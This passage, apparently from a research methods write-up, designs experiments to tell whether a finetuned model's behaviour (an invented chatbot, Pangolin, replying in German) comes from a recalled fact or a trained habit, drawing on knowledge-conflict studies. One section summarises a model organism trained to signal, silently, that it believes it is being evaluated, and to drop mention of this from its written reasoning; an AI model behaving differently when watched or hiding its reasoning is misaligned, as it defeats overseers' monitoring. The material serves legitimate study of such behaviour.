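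The training documents also need variety, and a recall check can miss a lack of it. Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety hardly changed answers to direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that relied on the fact indirectly. A model trained on repetitive text about Pangolin might therefore state the fact correctly and still reply in English. Sutradhar and Roger got variety by combining eighteen document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact: stating it outright, taking it for granted, mentioning it in passing, and elaborating on it. A final edit removed hedging and any reference to the true version. For Pangolin, that would mean removing any mention of other languages it might use.

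Training a model on a single subject can make it bring that subject up where it doesn't belong. Slocum's team reduced this by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which the model was given as input but not trained to produce. Without such measures, the Pangolin model might start answering in German whatever chatbot name the prompt gave it.

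Adding demonstrations for other chatbots, as Berglund and colleagues did, might strengthen a weak effect, but it could also teach the model to look descriptions up. The test would then detect retrieval that the experimenter had trained into the model. The benefit is also unreliable. Meinke and Evans instead added 200 descriptions that correctly matched their demonstrations, to show the model that descriptions could be trusted. The effect of the other descriptions was 0.42 ± 0.36 nats with this addition and 0.58 ± 0.36 without it. An experimenter who adds such material should give it to every comparison model too.

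### Confirming the fact and the behaviour

The finetuned model should correctly answer "What language does Pangolin reply in?", and it should reply in German to questions that don't mention German. The original model should do neither. The two checks should be run in separate conversations so that one can't influence the other. The question about Pangolin's language should also be asked in several wordings, since recall can depend on a question's final words.

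If a model states the fact but replies in English, the contradiction has no behaviour to change. If a model replies in German but can't state the fact, it is less likely to be retrieving the fact when it replies, though it may only fail to recall the fact when asked that kind of question.

The published experiment closest to the whole test suggests two more checks. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would signal without words that it had recognised an evaluation. They invented a company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the section sign (§) to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about these models (about 90 million tokens), then trained it on edited transcripts of its own replies.

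Experimenters can check whether the model applies the fact to itself. Adding the system prompt "You are a member of the X100 series of models developed by Guild AI" raised the share of replies containing § from 0.5% to 18.9% on one set of multiple-choice safety questions, and from 90.8% to 99.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A Pangolin experiment should therefore identify the model as Pangolin in the same words in every cell.

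The other check concerns written reasoning, which many current models produce before they reply. After training on the documents alone, the X100 model wrote § in its reasoning on 56% of tasks, although the system prompt did not mention the sign. It was recalling the fact in writing and deciding whether to act on it. After training on the edited transcripts, § appeared in only 0.5% of the final model's reasoning, but its replies still contained the sign. Contradicting the fact is meant to answer questions such as whether the final model was still recalling it silently. With written reasoning switched on, a model can copy the stored fact into its own context and then read it there, so the main test should run with written reasoning off. A second run with it on would show whether the model ever mentions the fact.

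### Four kinds of contradicting prompt

Contradicting prompts differ in how much they could change the behaviour of a model that isn't using a stored fact at all.

| Kind | Sample wording | Possible effect without a stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | "Pangolin replies in French." | Makes French more likely in any model that can follow a description |
| Withdrawal | "Pangolin no longer replies in German." | Discourages German, but also puts the word "German" in the prompt |
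| Discredited training | "Your training documents gave the wrong language for Pangolin." | May make the model more cautious; names no language |
| Changed premise | "Latent's only assistant is Ocelot." | Little, since it mentions neither a language nor a reply |

A replacement fact gives the model the clearest alternative, but it is also the easiest for the model to obey as if it were an instruction. Presupposing the new fact can make the sentence less like an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger used both forms to challenge models that had learned that New York City was Canada's capital and lay high in the Himalayas. One question cited official sources that name Ottawa as the capital and asked the model to reconcile the two accounts. Another asked for scenic ferry routes, taking for granted that New York lies on the Atlantic coast. The equivalent for Pangolin would be "Teachers like Pangolin's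 French replies," followed by the question about the weather. Sutradhar and Roger scored whether the model's answers kept to the false fact, whereas the Pangolin test would score the language of a reply on an unrelated topic.

A withdrawal such as "no longer replies in German" names no new language, so a model that looks the fact up should fall back on its default, which for an English question is English. The log-odds should then compare German with English, since nothing in the prompt favours French. The original model was already unlikely to reply in German, so its log-odds probably won't fall and might even rise because the prompt mentions German. If they fall in the finetuned model, the withdrawal has weakened something that finetuning added. That could still be a habit rather than a stored fact, because a model can obey "no longer replies in German" as easily as "replies in French".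 A brief search found no published experiment that withdraws a finetuned fact about behaviour in this way, so this variant is a proposal.

Slocum's team tried discrediting the training on facts about the world. They told their models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced how often the models finetuned on documents gave answers that fitted the false fact. The wording suits the cake example better than the Pangolin one. A model that distrusts 450°F can fall back on the 350°F it learned in pretraining, but it can't use common sense to work out which language a fictional chatbot uses.

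Such a warning can also fail because the model can't identify which information to distrust. When Slocum and colleagues asked their models to identify the false information they had recently learned, the models finetuned with the tag and the web text rarely could. If a general warning has no effect on Pangolin's German, perhaps the model never connected the warning to it. Naming Pangolin in the warning, as in the table, makes this less likely. The warning could still affect habits as well, because a model trained on German replies could also respond to being told that its training was wrong.

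### Changing the premise

A changed premise leaves the fact about behaviour alone but alters something that determines whether the fact applies. Donnelly's experiment did this with three sentences, each added to the system prompt that identified the model as an X100. None of them mentioned the section sign. The figures are percentages of replies containing the section sign.

| Questions | Identity only | "You are not currently being evaluated" | "You are currently deployed for use by an enterprise customer" | "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation" |
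|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 83.3 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 94.3 |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 62.1 |

Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the behaviour, even though the denial contains the word "evaluated". That is mildly encouraging for withdrawals, which have to mention German to rule it out. Telling the model that a customer was using it had little effect on exam-like questions. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be evaluated and deployed at the same time, so this statement may not have contradicted anything. An experimenter should check that the two versions of a premise are incompatible.

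However, these large effects are little evidence that the model retrieves a stored fact. The training transcripts showed the model using the marker under evaluation and omitting it otherwise, first in 5,000 examples and then in 31,644 pairs of better and worse replies. Some of the transcripts included the system prompt about a capability evaluation. A model with a trained habit of marking evaluations would respond to the denial the same way as one that recalled a fact about X100 models. A better test would use the version saved before training on the transcripts, with a prompt that changes the rule itself, such as "X100 models mark evaluations with an asterisk". The experiment also lacked some comparisons, because the researchers ran the original Qwen model only without a system prompt, where it almost never produced the marker.

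#### The Ocelot version

For Pangolin, the experimenter can change which assistant a company makes. Finetuning teaches the model that Latent makes Pangolin, that Pangolin replies in German, and that another assistant, Ocelot, replies in French, but not who makes Ocelot. The prompt states "Latent's only assistant is Ocelot" and asks Latent's assistant about the weather. The word "only" rules out the possibility that Latent makes both.

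The original model has no information about Ocelot, and the prompt doesn't name a language, so nothing should make it switch to French. If the finetuned model switches, the change must come from something it learned in finetuning. This is the main advantage over a replacement, where the prompt itself mentions French. A brief search found no published experiment with this design, so this is also a proposal.

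Its weakness is that the name "Ocelot" might trigger French by itself, if finetuning on "Ocelot replies in French" tied the habit to the name. A control prompt that mentions Ocelot without linking it to Latent can measure this. "Marrow" below is a company that doesn't appear in the training text.

| Prompt, followed by a question to Latent's assistant | Inference-time retrieval | Derived conclusion about Latent's assistant | Habits tied to names |
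|---|---|---|---|
| "Latent's assistant replies within seconds." | German | German | German |
| "Latent's only assistant is Ocelot." | French | German | German from "Latent", French from "Ocelot" |
| "Marrow's only assistant is Ocelot." | German | German | Same mixture as in the row above |

The last two prompts contain almost the same words, so a habit triggered by names alone should produce almost the same behaviour after both. Retrieval predicts French only when Ocelot belongs to Latent. As an invented example, suppose the finetuned model's log-odds of German over French, $L$, are 3 after the first prompt, −2 after the second and 2 after the third, while the original model's stay at 0. Mentioning Ocelot then accounts for 1 nat of the shift towards French, and linking it to Latent accounts for another 4.

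The control doesn't remove the weakness entirely. The model might use the prompt to work out that it is Ocelot, then reply in French from a habit of doing so *as* Ocelot, without recalling any statement about Ocelot's language. A French reply would show that the model combined the new link with something it had learned about Ocelot, but not whether that was a fact or a habit.

One way to reduce this risk is to design the test so that the expected reply is in a language that never appears in the finetuning text. The documents could state that Pangolin replies in the main language of whichever city hosts its servers, and that the servers are in Vienna. The prompt would then say that the servers are in Lisbon. Finetuning would have created no association between Pangolin and Portuguese, so a Portuguese reply would be hard to explain as a habit tied to a name. The word "Lisbon" might encourage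 Portuguese in any model, but giving the original model the same prompt would show how much. Finetuning might also have produced a general tendency to match the language of a city in the prompt, so the finetuned model should also be tested with a prompt that mentions Lisbon in a sentence unrelated to the servers. This variant is also a proposal, and it is harder for the model, which has to recall the rule, apply the new premise and recall Lisbon's main language.

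*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that models falter when they have to combine a premise that contradicts their stored knowledge, such as Paris being in Italy, with the rest of what they know. A German reply in the Ocelot test could therefore just mean that the task was too hard. To check, the experimenter can give the same prompt in a separate conversation and ask which language Latent's assistant uses. If the model can't answer "French" even then, the German reply about the weather is poor evidence against retrieval.

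### A comparison model with a known habit

The original model shows what a contradicting prompt does without finetuning. To see what the prompt does to a habit, the experimenter also needs a model known to have one. The simplest way to make it is to finetune a second copy of the original model only on demonstrations, which pair English questions to Pangolin with German replies and never state which language Pangolin uses.

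The two finetuned models should be equally inclined towards German under the neutral prompt. Training on demonstrations usually changes behaviour faster than training on statements, so the experimenter can save the demonstration-trained model at frequent intervals and choose the version whose $L$ is closest to that of the statement-trained model. The values for individual questions should also have a similar spread, because two models with the same average might still differ if one favours German moderately on every question and the other favours it overwhelmingly on half and not at all on the rest. The share of English replies should match too.

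This model lets us measure how habits and prompts combine, instead of assuming that they add. Suppose both finetuned models have an $L$ of 4.5 under the neutral prompt and the original model is at 0. Under the French prompt, the original model falls to −4.5 and the model trained on statements falls to −3.5, which gives a ratio of 0.22 and looks like retrieval. If the model trained on demonstrations falls to −3, its ratio is 0.33, so the French prompt has suppressed a known habit almost as much. If it falls only to 0, its ratio is 1, and the low ratio in the model trained on statements is much better evidence that the behaviour depends on the fact.

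Meinke and Evans made the most similar published comparison, but their model trained on descriptions was also trained on the demonstrations. The Pangolin test requires a separate model for each kind of training. A brief search found no published contradiction test with a demonstration model matched for strength.

The training formats should match as well. Documents and chats could change a model's responsiveness to prompts in different ways, which would look like a difference between facts and habits. Slocum's result with conversations suggests putting the statements into chats too, and training on both sides of the conversation. The assistant's English answers in those chats would train the model against answering in German, so the demonstration model should receive the same number of English conversations on unrelated subjects.

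A model trained only on German replies may also be able to state that Pangolin replies in German. If it can, it has stored that fact, and its behaviour might depend on it. The experimenter should check by asking the model which language Pangolin replies in. A demonstration model that can't state the fact makes a better comparison than one that can.

### Irrelevant contradictions, agreement and direct questions

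The remaining comparisons use the same models and change only the prompt. An irrelevant contradiction denies something else that the model learned about Pangolin. For example, if the training documents also state that Latent released Pangolin in March, the prompt can state that Latent released it in June. This should not reduce the German replies. If it reduces them nearly as much as the French sentence does, the model is reacting to conflict in general, perhaps by distrusting everything it learned about Pangolin. Sutradhar and Roger used irrelevant facts in training rather than as a test. To teach the finetuned model to leave such facts out of its replies, they included ordinary requests preceded by an unrelated fact or no fact, together with the original model's answers.

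An agreeing prompt, which states that Pangolin replies in German, can help to separate a stubborn habit from a recalled fact that outweighs the prompt. Suppose the finetuned model keeps replying in German after the French sentence, with an $L$ of 4.5, and the agreeing sentence raises the original model's $L$ from 0 to 4.5. With the agreeing sentence, the finetuned model's $L$ would rise to 9 if a habit adds to the prompt's effect, but would stay at 4.5 if the model relies on its memory and ignores the prompt.

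Log-odds can't rise indefinitely, so the model trained on statements might stop short of 9 because it has reached a ceiling. A ceiling isn't the explanation if the demonstration model reaches 9 under the agreeing prompt and the model trained on statements doesn't. Even then, the test couldn't distinguish a habit from a recalled fact whose effect adds to the prompt's.

Slocum and colleagues added a system prompt asserting a false fact to models already finetuned on it, hoping to strengthen the effect. The prompt helped only marginally for moderately plausible facts, and for blatantly false ones it made the models noticeably *less* likely to give answers that fitted the fact. The small gains don't show whether the effects of prompt and training are additive, because they measured shares of answers rather than log-odds, and some of those shares were already high. But the losses show that an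 experimenter can't assume an agreeing prompt will strengthen the effect.

Finally, the experimenter should put the French sentence in the prompt of a new conversation, separate from the weather question, and ask the finetuned model which language Pangolin uses. The two answers together are more informative than either alone.

| Answer about Pangolin's language | Language of the weather reply | Likely interpretation |
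|---|---|---|
| French | French | The model uses the prompt in both cases, as retrieval predicts; a suppressed habit could look the same |
| French | German | The behaviour doesn't follow the fact that the model now states, which suggests a habit |
| German | German | The model has not accepted the contradiction, so the test says little about what the behaviour depends on |
| German | French | The model may be obeying the French sentence as an instruction without accepting it as a fact |

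The best evidence for direct reshaping, though not decisive, is a model that answers "French" when asked about the language but replies to other questions in German. The model could be copying "French" from the prompt while the stored German fact still affects its other replies. In the two-fact version, a stored conclusion about Latent's assistant could also produce this result.

### Varying the amount of training

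Testing a model at only one level of training can't show whether the mechanism changes during training. A behaviour might at first depend on recalling the fact and later become a habit, as Berglund and colleagues suspected in their reinforcement learning experiment. The persistence ratio would then start near 0 and rise as training continues. To check for this, the experimenter can save the model at several points and repeat the whole comparison at each, using a demonstration model matched to that level of training. A brief search found no published experiment that did this.

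Slocum's team trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, which suggests a range to cover. Models typically adopted a false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible facts benefited from more. Pangolin should need less, because a fact about an invented chatbot doesn't have to replace anything the model learned in pretraining. The number of documents and the number of training steps have separate effects. When the researchers kept the steps constant and repeated a smaller set of documents, results for the more plausible facts were only slightly worse, but the share of answers consistent with one blatantly false fact fell from 80% to 50%.

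The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can also affect whether a model stores the facts it is trained on. Besides their models with one fact each, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its system prompt. They put each document's fact in the tag before the document and tried three learning rates. With a false fact in the tag, all three produced the same level of acceptance within 64 steps. Without the tag, only the lowest rate left the model as it had been, because the two higher rates had also stored the facts in the weights. This difference did not show when the fact was in the prompt, so an experimenter has to test for storage with the fact absent.

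### Varying the repetition and place of the contradiction

Repeating the French sentence two, four or eight times makes the prompt more forceful, but this shouldn't lower the persistence ratio if the effects of the prompt and a habit add. If the prompt replaces a recalled fact as soon as the model reads it, the ratio should be near 0 after a single statement and stay there. A gradual fall is harder to interpret, because repetition could be suppressing a habit or increasing the prompt's influence relative to a memory's. The best guide is again the matched demonstration model, where a similar fall would suggest that repetition suppresses a habit.

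Published experiments have mostly repeated contradictions by arguing with the model. In Sutradhar and Roger's test, the user pushed back twice, the second time telling the model to correct itself. Slocum's team had a second language model argue against the false fact for four turns. These exchanges add social pressure and direct orders to the repeated claim, so they don't show what repetition alone would do. Repeating one plain sentence a controlled number of times has been proposed but not yet tried.

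A contradiction can appear in the system message, in the user's message or in a document that the user quotes. Donnelly's premises were in the system message, and Sutradhar and Roger's rebuttals came from the user. Models may give these sources different authority, so a model that keeps acting on a fact after a user contradicts it might stop if the same contradiction appears in the system message. A brief search found no study that puts the same contradiction of a finetuned fact in all three places and compares the effect on behaviour.

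A prompt can quote a document without endorsing what it says, and the model may also misreport the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o reversed a document's claim without saying so, although it was instructed to report what the document said and not to correct it. An experimenter who quotes an article about Pangolin's French replies should therefore ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the article says. If the model answers "German", it didn't take in the contradiction.

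Wording can matter as much as placement. Sutradhar and Roger found that models acted on false facts more often when the prompt presented them in a narrative style. Slocum's team had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the most effective one, which worked better than including a full description of a world where the fact was true. The Pangolin experimenter could choose a French sentence in the same way, but should do so using only the original model. Choosing the sentence that most reduces German in the finetuned model would bias the test towards a low persistence ratio.

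## Why a model may follow or ignore a prompt for other reasons

The test uses a sentence in the prompt to change what the model treats as true about Pangolin. Several things can affect how well such a sentence works, whichever explanation of the German replies is correct. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on knowledge conflict, in which the prompt contradicts information stored in the model's weights.

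The persistence ratio cancels out anything that changes the effect of the French sentence by the same amount in the finetuned and original models. It doesn't cancel out resistance to contradiction, which affects only the finetuned model, because the original model has stored nothing about Pangolin for the sentence to contradict.

### The memorisation ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in passages. They finetuned T5, a model from Google, to answer questions with the help of a passage, and kept the questions it answered correctly. Then they replaced the answer in each passage with another of the same type, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They measured how often the model still gave the original answer ($p_o$) and how often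 it gave the substitute ($p_s$), and combined the two in the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

The ratio is 0 if the model always follows the passage and 1 if it always follows its memory. One T5 model's ratio was 29.5% on questions from its finetuning data, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Finetuning can evidently make an answer harder to override with a passage, although this model was finetuned on question-answer pairs, which are closer to demonstrations than to declarative facts.

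If German is the original answer and French the substitute, the memorisation ratio is $M_R=1/(1+e^{-L})$, where $L$ is the finetuned model's log-odds of German over French under the contradicting prompt. The ratio therefore uses only one of the four cells in the Pangolin test. In the invented cases A, B and C it would be 1.8%, 50% and 1.1%, so it does not distinguish A from C. Studies that report the memorisation ratio, or similar shares of answers, show when a prompt overrides training, but they aren't designed to distinguish a recalled fact from a trained habit.

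The ratio also leaves out replies that match neither answer. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such replies to swapped passages and found that the model had invented nearly half of them. For Pangolin, the third possibility is a reply in English. If the French sentence makes the finetuned model revert to English, neither the memorisation ratio nor the persistence ratio will show it, which is another reason to report the share of English replies in every cell.

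### Strong memories can look like habits

Published estimates of how often models ignore a conflicting prompt vary widely. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes studies in which models often ignored it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024), models kept their old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. That study used real documents to correct wrong answers, whereas Longpre and colleagues used false passages to contradict right ones. Kortukov and colleagues attribute their result to the quality of the documents. Another possible reason is that wrong answers are often guesses, and a guess may be easier to override than a well-learned fact.

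Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions and supplied passages in which they had altered the answer. When the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. In the three models with available token probabilities, the more probable the model's answer had been without the passage, the less often it switched to the passage's answer. The strength of this relationship varied by subject, and at its steepest, a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of the stored answer went with a 4.5-point fall in the rate of following the passage. These models date from 2024, so their rates are no guide to current ones, and an experimenter should measure the rates in the model being tested.

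A model finetuned on thousands of documents may assign a very high probability to the fact that Pangolin replies in German. The recalled fact is then more likely to outweigh the French sentence, which raises the persistence ratio and makes the behaviour look like a habit. To reduce this bias, the experimenter can start with the least training that reliably produces German replies. The experimenter can also record the probability of "German" in the separate check that asks for Pangolin's language after the French sentence. A high probability means that the recalled fact has outweighed the prompt.

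#### Familiar names

Finetuning also makes the model familiar with Pangolin's name. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, studied the effect of familiarity in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They defined the persuasion score of a sentence $s$ as the amount by which it changes the probabilities of the possible answers $a$ to a question $q$:

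$$\psi(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid s,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

The susceptibility score of the person or place in the question is the average of this score over many sentences. The researchers compared real names with invented ones on 122 kinds of question. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open-ended. The effect was particularly strong for questions about an entity's official language, which resemble the question about Pangolin.

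Pangolin is an invented name, familiar to the finetuned model but not to the original. If familiarity alone makes a model's answers harder to change, the French sentence will move the finetuned model less than the original, and the persistence ratio will come out too high. Du and colleagues' result doesn't establish that familiarity alone has this effect, because models usually have stored answers about familiar names, and those answers could explain the resistance. To control for familiarity, the experimenter can finetune a comparison model on the same Pangolin documents with every statement about language removed, and use it in place of the original model in both halves of the ratio. The comparison model is familiar with Pangolin but has no stored language for the French sentence to contradict.

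#### Size and model family

Larger models are not consistently more or less likely to follow the prompt. On questions close to the training data, the memorisation ratio of Longpre's T5 models rose from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Kortukov and colleagues mention a later study of GPT-3 models in which the larger ones adopted new information more often.

Model families also differ in how much they rely on the prompt. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) presents a method for adjusting this reliance, and Qwen2.5-7B responded differently from the other models. The paper links this to earlier evidence that Qwen models are more confident in their stored knowledge when it conflicts with the prompt. Several of the finetuning experiments on false facts and habits used Qwen models, so their results may overstate how well stored facts resist a prompt in other families.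 Persistence ratios are therefore best compared only between versions of the same model.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

A contradiction is weaker if the text around it still supports the old answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) began by repeating the method of swapping names, which produces evidence such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 tended to keep their stored answers. The researchers then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting each false answer, and the models usually accepted it. When the prompt contained two such passages, eight models had memorisation ratios between 1.7% and 15.8% on questions about people, places and works. Xie and colleagues suggest that the swapped passages failed because details such as the monument still pointed to Washington.

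Models are also less likely to follow a claim that isn't credible. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o accepted Sevastopol as the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol, but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". Models also followed an altered number less often the further it was from the original. In Longpre's most extreme swaps, where a name or place replaced a number or date, the model gave its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

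To a model with no information about Pangolin, "Pangolin replies in French" is no less plausible than "Pangolin replies in German". But if the training documents explain that Latent built Pangolin in Munich for German schools, a bare statement that Pangolin replies in French does not contradict those details. They make the statement less plausible to the finetuned model, but not to a model without that training. This would raise the persistence ratio even if the finetuned model were retrieving the fact for every reply.

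The simplest remedy is to leave explanations of why the chatbot writes in German out of the training documents. Alternatively, the contradicting prompt can replace these explanations as well as the fact itself, using a short passage about a chatbot built in Lyon for French schools. This passage encourages every model to write in French, so the comparison models must also receive it.

### Wording, order and length

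Small changes to a prompt can change whether a model follows the prompt or its memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that the components that push a model towards the prompt or towards its memory can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. This may be one reason for the effect. An experimenter should therefore use several wordings and report how much the result varies between them. The table lists some features with known effects.

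| Feature of the prompt | What researchers found | Likely bias in the persistence ratio | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the trained answer, as in "French, not German" | Xie and colleagues: with one passage for each answer, memorisation ratios were 43–65% | Upwards | Leave "German" out, or mention it in the neutral prompt too |
| Gives both answers in a fixed order | Xie and colleagues: Llama 2 7B had a memorisation ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 83% when it came second; GPT-4 hardly changed | Either way | Run both orders |
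| Adds emphasis, as in "Definitely, Pangolin replies in French" | Du and colleagues: emphasis made sentences more persuasive for yes–no questions, but generally not for open ones | Probably small for a question about the weather | Use the same degree of emphasis in the neutral prompt |
| Orders the model to rely only on the prompt | Wu and colleagues: GPT-4 followed passages more, and the strength of its own answer mattered less, than when they invited it to use its judgement | Downwards | Give the same order to the model trained on demonstrations |
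| Adds other documents | Wu and colleagues: GPT-4o kept a correct stored answer 54% of the time with five documents and 36% with one; Claude Opus hardly changed | Upwards | Add the same documents to the neutral prompt |

Kortukov and colleagues found the same effect in real documents, where models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared in the text that corrected it. This is a problem for withdrawals such as "Pangolin no longer replies in German", which has to include the word "German".

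Withdrawals are also hard to interpret. Du and colleagues compared plain statements with negated ones, such as "The capital of Slovenia is not Oz." In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the two differed significantly in persuasiveness on 74% of the open questions, but the negated statement was stronger on some and weaker on others. The persuasion score also can't show whether a negated statement moved the model away from the answer it denied, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. For example, if a model is equally likely to reply in German or French, a sentence that raises the probability of either language to 98.9% has a score of 0.63 nats.

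*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a prompt moves the answers towards a chosen target. With only two languages to compare, the change in $L$ already shows which one became more likely. The experimenter can measure that change in the comparison model for each withdrawal and discard any that makes German more likely.

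#### Long prompts and unrelated text

In *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025), models relied more on stored knowledge as the conflicting prompt grew longer. If the French sentence is in a long article, the model may keep replying in German because it made little use of the article, which would bias the ratio upwards. Testing the same sentence alone in a short prompt is a useful check.

Unrelated text can also suppress a stored answer without contradicting it. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage unrelated to the question, it chose its stored answer only 9.8% of the time. With three such passages, the figure was 5.9%. It usually said it was uncertain. The effect was probably larger because they asked models to answer from the evidence and offered "Uncertain" as an option. Still, if the neutral prompt contained no added sentence, an effect that any sentence might have would be attributed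 to the contradiction, and the ratio would be too low. Adding the matched sentence "Pangolin replies within seconds" to the neutral prompt corrects for this. A third prompt with no added sentence would show whether the matched sentence itself reduces the German replies.

The names in the prompt may also affect recall. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model after a single training step, that recall of a new fact can fail if a prominent word from the training passage is missing. If every training document mentions Latent, a contradicting prompt without that name might weaken recall of the fact regardless of what the prompt states about French, which would again lower the ratio. The two prompts should contain the same names, and the training documents should not all mention the same name.

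*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant text makes models write shorter reasoning. This complicates the secondary run, which has written reasoning switched on, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to write down the stored fact. The paper's experiments used thousands of tokens of irrelevant text, so the effect should matter mainly for contradictions inside long documents.

### Failing to combine the prompt with stored knowledge

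A changed premise, such as "Latent's only assistant is Ocelot", requires more of the model than a replacement does, because the model has to set aside one stored fact and still use the others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder tested this ability in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked yes–no causal questions about what would follow from combining it with ordinary knowledge.

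When the premise agreed with the models' stored knowledge, accuracy was at least 90%. When the premise added something new, accuracy without finetuning fell to between 60% and 75%. One such premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted stored knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Finetuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped only slightly with contradictions.

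Some of these questions have debatable answers, which weakens the result. One premise was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. A model could apply the premise and still answer no, because so much rain would be bad for a cactus. The low score may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what follows from a strange premise.

Such a failure biases the Ocelot test towards persistence, so that retrieval looks like a derived conclusion or a habit. Besides asking directly which language Latent's assistant uses, a tester can run a control by stating "Marrow's only assistant is Ocelot" and putting the weather question to *Marrow's* assistant. The training text doesn't mention Marrow, so this premise adds a fact without contradicting one. If the model replies in French, it can combine a new premise with what it learned about Ocelot. If it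 replies in English or German, the test about Latent may be too hard for it. Passing the control doesn't prove that the model could override a stored fact, because the models in the study handled contradictions less well than additions.

Yamin and colleagues also found the opposite failure. They trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts until the models could combine two facts, then finetuned them to apply premises that changed one of the facts. The models quickly learned to repeat the name given in the premise. This worked when that name was the final answer, but they never did well when the premise was irrelevant, even though a third of the finetuning examples had irrelevant premises. The same models reached 100% accuracy when finetuned to write out their steps with no conflicting premise, so the difficulty didn't come from finetuning in general.

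A Pangolin model that copies in this way would reply in French because the word "French" is in the prompt. Finetuned models may copy more than the original, which would make the persistence ratio too low. To detect this, the experimenter can state that Marlin, an invented chatbot that never appears in the training text, replies in French, and then ask Pangolin about the weather. Models are usually influenced more by sentences about the subject of the question. In Du and colleagues' experiment, such sentences were significantly more persuasive than sentences about other people or places on at least 95% of the open questions. If the Marlin sentence moves the finetuned Pangolin model towards French nearly as much as the sentence about Pangolin does, the model is probably copying.

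### Finetuning can change how a model uses any prompt

Finetuning can change how much a model relies on prompts in general, so the original model is an imperfect baseline even for prompts unrelated to Pangolin. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of this effect by Goyal and colleagues, who called it "context-parametric inversion". Finetuning on examples that a model could answer without the supplied text substantially increased its reliance on stored knowledge, because training reinforced the answers it could already give.

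*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three ordinary instruction datasets and found that few of their conversations required the model to use text the user had supplied. The paper's hypothesis is that models trained on such data learn to give the user's text less weight.

Finetuning can also have the opposite effect. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied how much supporting text Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters received during finetuning. Models trained with more text made better use of helpful passages in health, economics, law and psychology, but they generally did worse when a passage conflicted with the correct answer. Longpre and colleagues produced a similar shift by adding passages with swapped answers to their training data, which cut the memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

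The direction is hard to predict for a model trained on statements about Pangolin. In a long document that repeats the fact, earlier mentions of German help the model predict later ones, which might teach it to rely on its context. A one-line paraphrase has no earlier mention to use. Repetition within documents could therefore affect the persistence ratio, so the comparison models should train on documents of the same length and structure.

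Following a fact in a prompt is also different from obeying an instruction, and a model could read the French sentence as either. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) finetuned Vicuna-7B on tasks that depended on a supplied passage. This made the model more faithful to passages but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested finetuning on new knowledge, which is very close to what the Pangolin experimenter does. This finetuning consistently harmed instruction following, mathematics and programming, and moved models back towards their state before post-training.

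The size of the resulting bias is easy to calculate. As before, let $f$ be the effect of finetuning on $L$ under the neutral prompt, and $c$ the effect of the French sentence on the original model. Suppose the sentence has only a fraction $r$ of that effect on the finetuned model. The persistence ratio then changes by

$$\frac{(r-1)\,c}{f}$$

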